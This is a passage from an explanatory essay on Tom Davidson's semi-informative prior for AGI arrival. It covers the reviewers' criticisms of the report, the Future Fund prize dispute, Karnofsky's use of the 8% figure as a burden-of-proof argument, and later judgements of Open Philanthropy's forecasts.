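| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |

These figures would be the same if the three missing achievements were the last of a thousand. Because the model treats the achievements as independent, 997 successes would not raise the probability of the next one. Researchers with such a record would surely be more hopeful, so the low figures in the table are also open to doubt.

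The simple model cannot represent the belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070 but not before or after. Davidson doesn't see this as a serious fault, because nobody in 1956 had good grounds for singling out such a period. Someone who expects success soon after the last prerequisite is in place needs to know which prerequisites are still missing, and Davidson's method deliberately leaves that information out.

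### Leaving out what AI can do

Davidson excludes what AI systems have achieved and comparisons between them and the brain. He lists estimates of the computation needed for AGI among the evidence he leaves out, but three of his four versions based on computation use them.

The exclusion means that a year without AGI is a failed trial whatever else happened in it. AI systems settled famous mathematical problems in 2026, but the year lowers the estimate just as much as if they had achieved nothing. Rapid progress can affect the result only indirectly, by attracting more researchers or more spending on computation and so increasing the number of future trials.

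Recent years without AGI have lowered the estimate only slightly. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and calendar-year trials, the chance of AGI within the next ten years was 2.68% at the end of 2020 and would be 2.64% at the end of 2026. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls much faster, almost entirely because fewer years remain. The more serious problem is that no achievement short of AGI can raise the estimate.

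Davidson points out that excluding other evidence made the near-term forecasts too high in 2021. AI systems were then far from able to run a company or conduct scientific research, which was a good reason to lower the chance of AGI in the next few years. Other excluded evidence supported higher forecasts for the coming decades. Expert surveys gave higher probabilities than his method did, and Ajeya Cotra's bio anchors forecast gave slightly higher ones.

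Davidson expects people to adjust his prior in light of such evidence, and he accepts that a prior of this kind is sometimes useless. Nobody needs one to forecast the release of the next iPhone if the date has been announced. To forecast the number of transistors on a chip, it is better to measure the rate of progress and extrapolate. Davidson thought AGI was different, but he says people who are more confident in the direct evidence should rely less on his figures.

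How much the prior matters after the adjustment depends on the strength of the evidence. Suppose someone judges the progress so far to be ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. By Bayes' theorem, their odds of AGI by 2036 then rise tenfold. The table applies this tenfold update, and a hundredfold one, to Davidson's low, central and high estimates.

| Starting estimate | After tenfold evidence | After hundredfold evidence |
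|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 18% | 69% | 96% |

With tenfold evidence, the starting estimate still determines whether AGI by 2036 looks unlikely or more likely than not. With hundredfold evidence, even the lowest estimate rises to about even odds. Davidson's framework gives no way to choose between ten and a hundred. That choice requires a view of what AI systems would be able to do in the years just before AGI, one of the difficult questions he wanted to postpone.

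## How reviewers, Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky used the estimate

Open Philanthropy funds work on the risks of advanced AI and wanted forecasts of AGI to inform its grants. It already had Karnofsky's 2016 forecast of a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Cotra's bio anchors report estimated how much computation AGI would need and when someone could afford it. Davidson instead used a method that ignored how good AI systems were. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter summary of his report, Davidson credits Nick Beckstead with prompting the work and thanks Karnofsky, Cotra and Carlsmith for comments.

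The 8% estimate therefore came from the organisation whose views it might have contradicted. Davidson also writes that he sometimes judged his inputs by whether the resulting probability seemed reasonable, and looked for a combination where the inputs and the result both did. This is a sensible way to catch absurd inputs such as Laplace's 1/2, but it means the 8% partly reflects what already seemed reasonable to a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Its closeness to Karnofsky's earlier figure is thus only weak evidence for either figure.

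### The academic reviews

Before publishing, Open Philanthropy obtained three reviews, from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, the economist Robin Hanson, and the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. The reviewers read a draft that put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 7%, with a range of 1% to 17%.

Halpern called Davidson's report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive. He thought its central figure was as reasonable as any other single number, but said he wouldn't bet money on it. He mainly objected to using a single probability at all. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias both give heads a probability of 1/2, but only the first has good grounds for the number. Davidson keeps track of such differences while he updates on past failures, but loses them when he averages everything into one probability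 for 2036.

Halpern thought this mattered because people would use the number to make decisions. In his reply, Davidson worked through an invented example of a funder deciding whether to invest in AI safety research. The table shows how good each outcome would be.

| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the funder has five equally weighted forecasts, and only one puts AGI near. Investing then has an expected value of 3/5, compared with 1 for not investing, so a funder who maximises expected value will not invest. Halpern prefers to minimise weighted regret, where regret is how far a choice falls short of the best one available. The funder risks a regret of 1 by investing if AGI is far away, but 2 by not investing if AGI is near, so a funder following Halpern's rule will invest.

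With these payoffs, maximising expected value favours investing only if the chance that AGI is near exceeds one third. If one forecast puts AGI near and the others, all equally weighted, put it far away, Halpern's rule favours investing as long as the first forecast has at least half the weight of each of the others, however many there are. A funder who adopts the rule must therefore decide which forecasts deserve comparable weight, which is as much a matter of judgement as choosing the first-trial probability.

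Davidson replied that he had wanted to start with the simplest version of the analysis. To compare decision rules, he would have had to list what funders might do and how valuable each action would be for different AGI arrival dates. That is a fair reason to leave the comparison out of one report, but people who used his figure had to choose a decision rule themselves.

Halpern also suspected that ten smart people would soon think of factors Davidson had missed. A government hostile to AI research might come to power, or a country might attack a rival that seemed to have made a major breakthrough. Either event would change the chance of success from one trial to the next. Davidson agreed that he had probably left out such unknowns and said readers should treat his results as one perspective on the question.

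Hájek and Strasser objected that the draft's 7.3% was too precise, in a passage quoted in a comment on Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues' *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022). They thought the vague inputs and subjective choices called for a wider range, or perhaps an imprecise probability. Davidson's range of 1% to 18% contains exact probabilities that different people might reasonably hold. On the view Hájek and Strasser describe, the evidence may be too poor to justify any exact probability, and a reasonable person's belief would be the interval itself.

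Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) begins by contrasting papers that set out their assumptions with those that make readers dig for them. His main criticism, which the same commenter quotes, concerned the shape of the forecast. Davidson's simple model makes success most likely at the start and less likely each year after that. Hanson thought the real distribution might be a lump, with little chance in the early years and most of the probability around some later date. The two shapes can have the same median but differ greatly in their lowest percentiles, which is where a forecast of 8% by 2036 falls.

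For example, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives even odds of success within 299 years and, after 64 years of failure, a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. After the same failures, a bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 100 years gives about 0.5%, which shows how large the error could be. Davidson's test with several required achievements had raised the forecast instead, but he held the chance of success within the first century fixed. Here the median is fixed, and the bell curve lowers the chance within the first century to about 2%. Hanson's criticism is therefore strongest for someone more confident in the median than in the chance within the first century, though Davidson's evidence from past successes is mainly about the first century.

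A reader of Epoch AI's explainer went further and called the first-trial probability useless, arguing that research has no clear-cut first trial. This objection is less damaging, because a forecaster can instead set the input by estimating how likely success was within the first fifty or hundred years.

### The Future Fund dispute

The reviews became controversial in September 2022, when the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for work that would change its views about AI. Beckstead, by then at the Future Fund, put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. He and his colleagues offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved the 2043 figure to 10% or 45%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%.

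Beckstead explained that he had blended several intuitive models. One was a prior like Davidson's, which he said gave a non-trivial chance of AGI within twenty years before any detailed modelling. He thought Davidson's was the best version and cited its 8% probability of AGI by 2036. He said he had long held this view. The report he had prompted stated that view more carefully, but he did not present the report as his reason for holding it.

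The blogger nostalgebraist replied that experts would be more willing to enter if the Future Fund explained why earlier criticism had not changed its mind. Nostalgebraist judged all three reviews of Davidson's report to be strongly negative, and thought that someone who agreed with any of them would not use the report to guide decisions as Karnofsky and Beckstead did.

Davidson answered that he had published a response to each review. He said that the passages quoted from Halpern and from Hájek and Strasser were about excessive precision and the use of a single probability, and did not show that the estimate was too high or too low. He also thought the reviews were more positive overall than the quotations suggested, and pointed to Halpern's praise. Greg Colbourn, another commenter, similarly said that the reviewers had criticised the model without giving different answers. He thought the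 true probabilities were higher than the Future Fund's.

Davidson is right that Halpern and the two philosophers gave no reason to move the 8% in a particular direction. But nostalgebraist objected to using the number for decisions, and Halpern was plainly critical of that use. Davidson's defence also did not cover Hanson's criticism, the only one of the three aimed at the size of the 2036 figure. That criticism gives a reason to distrust the figure, though a lump of probability centred on the middle of this century would make AGI by 2036 more likely.

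An argument like Halpern's would not have won the largest prizes, because they rewarded only changes in a probability. The commenter weeatquince raised the related problem that entrants would think it out of scope to argue that long-range forecasts deserve little weight in decisions. At best, such an argument would have been eligible for a separate $200,000 prize for a standard critique of the Future Fund's position.

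FTX filed for bankruptcy before the competition ended, and Beckstead directed entrants to a contest that Open Philanthropy planned for 2023. In that contest, Open Philanthropy gave one of two first prizes to an essay arguing that financial markets are not pricing in advanced AI within thirty years, and a second prize to Zach Freitas-Groff for a set of reference-class priors on AI catastrophe. It also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, and called the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

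### Karnofsky and the burden of proof

Karnofsky had used the report for a narrower purpose in 2021, in his essay series *The Most Important Century*, where he argues that AI could make this century the most important in human history. In *AI Timelines*, one of the later essays, he brings together the forecasts on which he bases his own.

| Forecast | By 2036 | By mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
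| Davidson's prior | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |
| Bio anchors | Over 10% | About 50% by 2055 | About 80% |
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% by 2060 | About 70% |
| Karnofsky's own view | Over 10% | About 50% by 2060 | About two thirds |

The first two forecasts are close for 2036 but very far apart by 2100. Karnofsky does not try to reconcile them because he uses them for different purposes. He lists bio anchors and the survey as probability estimates, and puts Davidson's prior under a separate heading about the burden of proof.

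In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky writes that many people react to talk of transformative AI this century by saying that such a wild claim needs extraordinarily good arguments. He suggests that this reaction usually rests on a simple comparison that makes the claim look very unlikely. For example, a founder who expects to build the next Google has to explain away the many start-ups that failed. For AI, the comparison might be with the decades in which researchers have tried and failed.

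Davidson's prior measures how much that record should count against AGI. People have been trying to build AGI for only about 65 years, so the next few decades could contain a large share of all the effort ever made, and the problem may still take decades rather than millennia to solve. Success in that time would be unlikely if they had already failed for thousands of years. Karnofsky concludes that his probabilities do not face an enormous burden of proof.

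By Bayes' theorem, moving from Davidson's 8% probability of AGI by 2036 to Karnofsky's 10% requires evidence only about 1.3 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it does not. Moving from 13% to 50% by 2060 requires a factor of 6.7, and moving from 20% to two thirds by 2100 requires a factor of 8. Karnofsky describes Davidson's figures as "not much lower" than his own, which is fair for 2036 but understates the gap for the later dates.

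A reader who prefers Davidson's low estimates of 1%, 3% and 5% would have to multiply the odds by about 11, 32 and 38 respectively. These are large factors, but a founder facing odds of a million to one would need a far larger one. Karnofsky's conclusion would also hold despite a large error of the kind Hanson described. If the right prior for 2036 were 0.8% instead of 8%, reaching 10% would require multiplying the odds by about 14. Such an error would affect Beckstead's use of the prior more, because he blended it into his own betting odds.

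### Different events and shared numbers

Karnofsky compares Davidson's probabilities for AGI with his own for transformative AI, in particular what he calls PASTA, AI systems that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He notes that AGI would include PASTA. If so, transformative AI is at least as likely as AGI by any given date, and Davidson's figures are, if anything, too low for it.

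This difference helps Karnofsky's argument, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate. Systems that automated research while remaining poor at other work, or while costing more than the people they replaced, would be transformative without meeting Davidson's definition of AGI. Davidson's reference classes are too broad to separate transformative AI from AGI. Either could be an ambitious goal of a serious research field, so a forecaster might reasonably choose 1/300 for both. Karnofsky says he doesn't consider the mismatch a major issue.

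The second difficulty is that bio anchors and Davidson's prior share some inputs. In his computation-based versions, Davidson bases the estimate for the brain on Carlsmith's work and takes the one for evolution from Cotra. He also takes his forecasts of spending and hardware prices from Cotra's draft. If she had underestimated how fast spending would grow, both forecasts would be too low for the same reason. Davidson also cites the survey in Karnofsky's table as evidence that AGI is feasible, which is a smaller overlap.

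Without the computation-based versions, Davidson's estimates for 2036 are 4% from calendar years and 8% from research, which average 6%. His low estimate of 1% gives computation no weight. The argument about the burden of proof therefore does not depend on the borrowed numbers. But bio anchors and the prior agree on 2036 partly because of those numbers, so treating the two forecasts as separate confirmations of a 10% chance would count some of the same evidence twice.

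*Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that six of the nine pieces linked in the table are Open Philanthropy analyses, as Karnofsky discloses, and asks him to state how much weight he gives each source. The critics still thought his selection struck a good balance between being representative and being brief.

An equal average of Davidson's prior, bio anchors and the survey gives about a 40% chance by 2060, compared with Karnofsky's 50%. Karnofsky therefore seems to have given Davidson's figure little weight as a forecast of the date, which fits his description of it as a test of the burden of proof.

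Karnofsky also reports that the reviewers of these analyses disagreed significantly with them, but that none showed that any report contradicted a clear expert consensus. This is a low bar, since he says in the same essay that there is no field of experts on the question. He argues for acting without a consensus, because he thinks that waiting for one could take too long and that wider attention is the best way to attract strong rebuttals.

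### Later judgements

Later criticism has come mostly from people who think Open Philanthropy expected AGI too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, makes this charge in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. He argues that funding before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 was effectively controlled by a low estimate of the risk of ruin and a median forecast of about thirty years to AGI, which he traces to bio anchors. He does not accept a stated 10% chance of AGI by 2036 as a defence, comparing it to an expert on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will go down within a week, just as passengers start to head for the lifeboats.

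In one reply, a researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that a median of about thirty years was a fair summary of the organisation's view around 2020. But he recalled that only bio anchors gave that figure and that Davidson's prior pointed to a much later date. He doubted that the long median had much effect on technical grants, because people preferred to fund work that would help if AGI came soon. He thought Open Philanthropy deserved credit for taking seriously a non-trivial chance of AGI within two decades when most people did not.

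The same 8% or 10% can have opposite effects on different readers, as the exchange shows. Karnofsky used it to persuade people who thought AGI was too far-fetched to plan for, but someone who already expected AGI soon could take it as a reason to wait. Davidson's median, which falls after 2100, would have been an even stronger reason to wait if funders had treated it as their best guess.

Opinions of bio anchors had been mixed from early on. In *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander stressed how much Open Philanthropy's view mattered, since the organization probably controlled most of the money in the field. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post quotes him as saying that reading Cotra's report had changed his mind by more than "literally zero". Beckstead and colleagues noted that Cotra had shortened her own timelines by September 2022.

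In *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a discussion of a later retrospective on bio anchors, one commenter had changed his mind about the direction of its biases. He concluded that guessing at forecasters' motives was a poor substitute for looking at their arguments and track record.

The researcher who answered Yudkowsky thought that bio anchors had put AGI too late mainly because Cotra left out how much AI would speed up its own development before becoming transformative. Davidson addressed this in a later report on AI takeoff speeds, which Open Philanthropy published two months after ChatGPT appeared. The researcher still considered bio anchors a flawed way to forecast AGI, but better than any other. He was uneasy about the premise that human technology lags behind nature by roughly the same amount in different domains, because it had little written support.

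The omission also affects Davidson's prior. If AI systems do a growing share of the research, the effective number of researchers rises faster than the 11% a year he assumed. If he had used the 16% growth rate from his high estimate, his central research-based figure for 2036 would have been about 11% instead of 8%.
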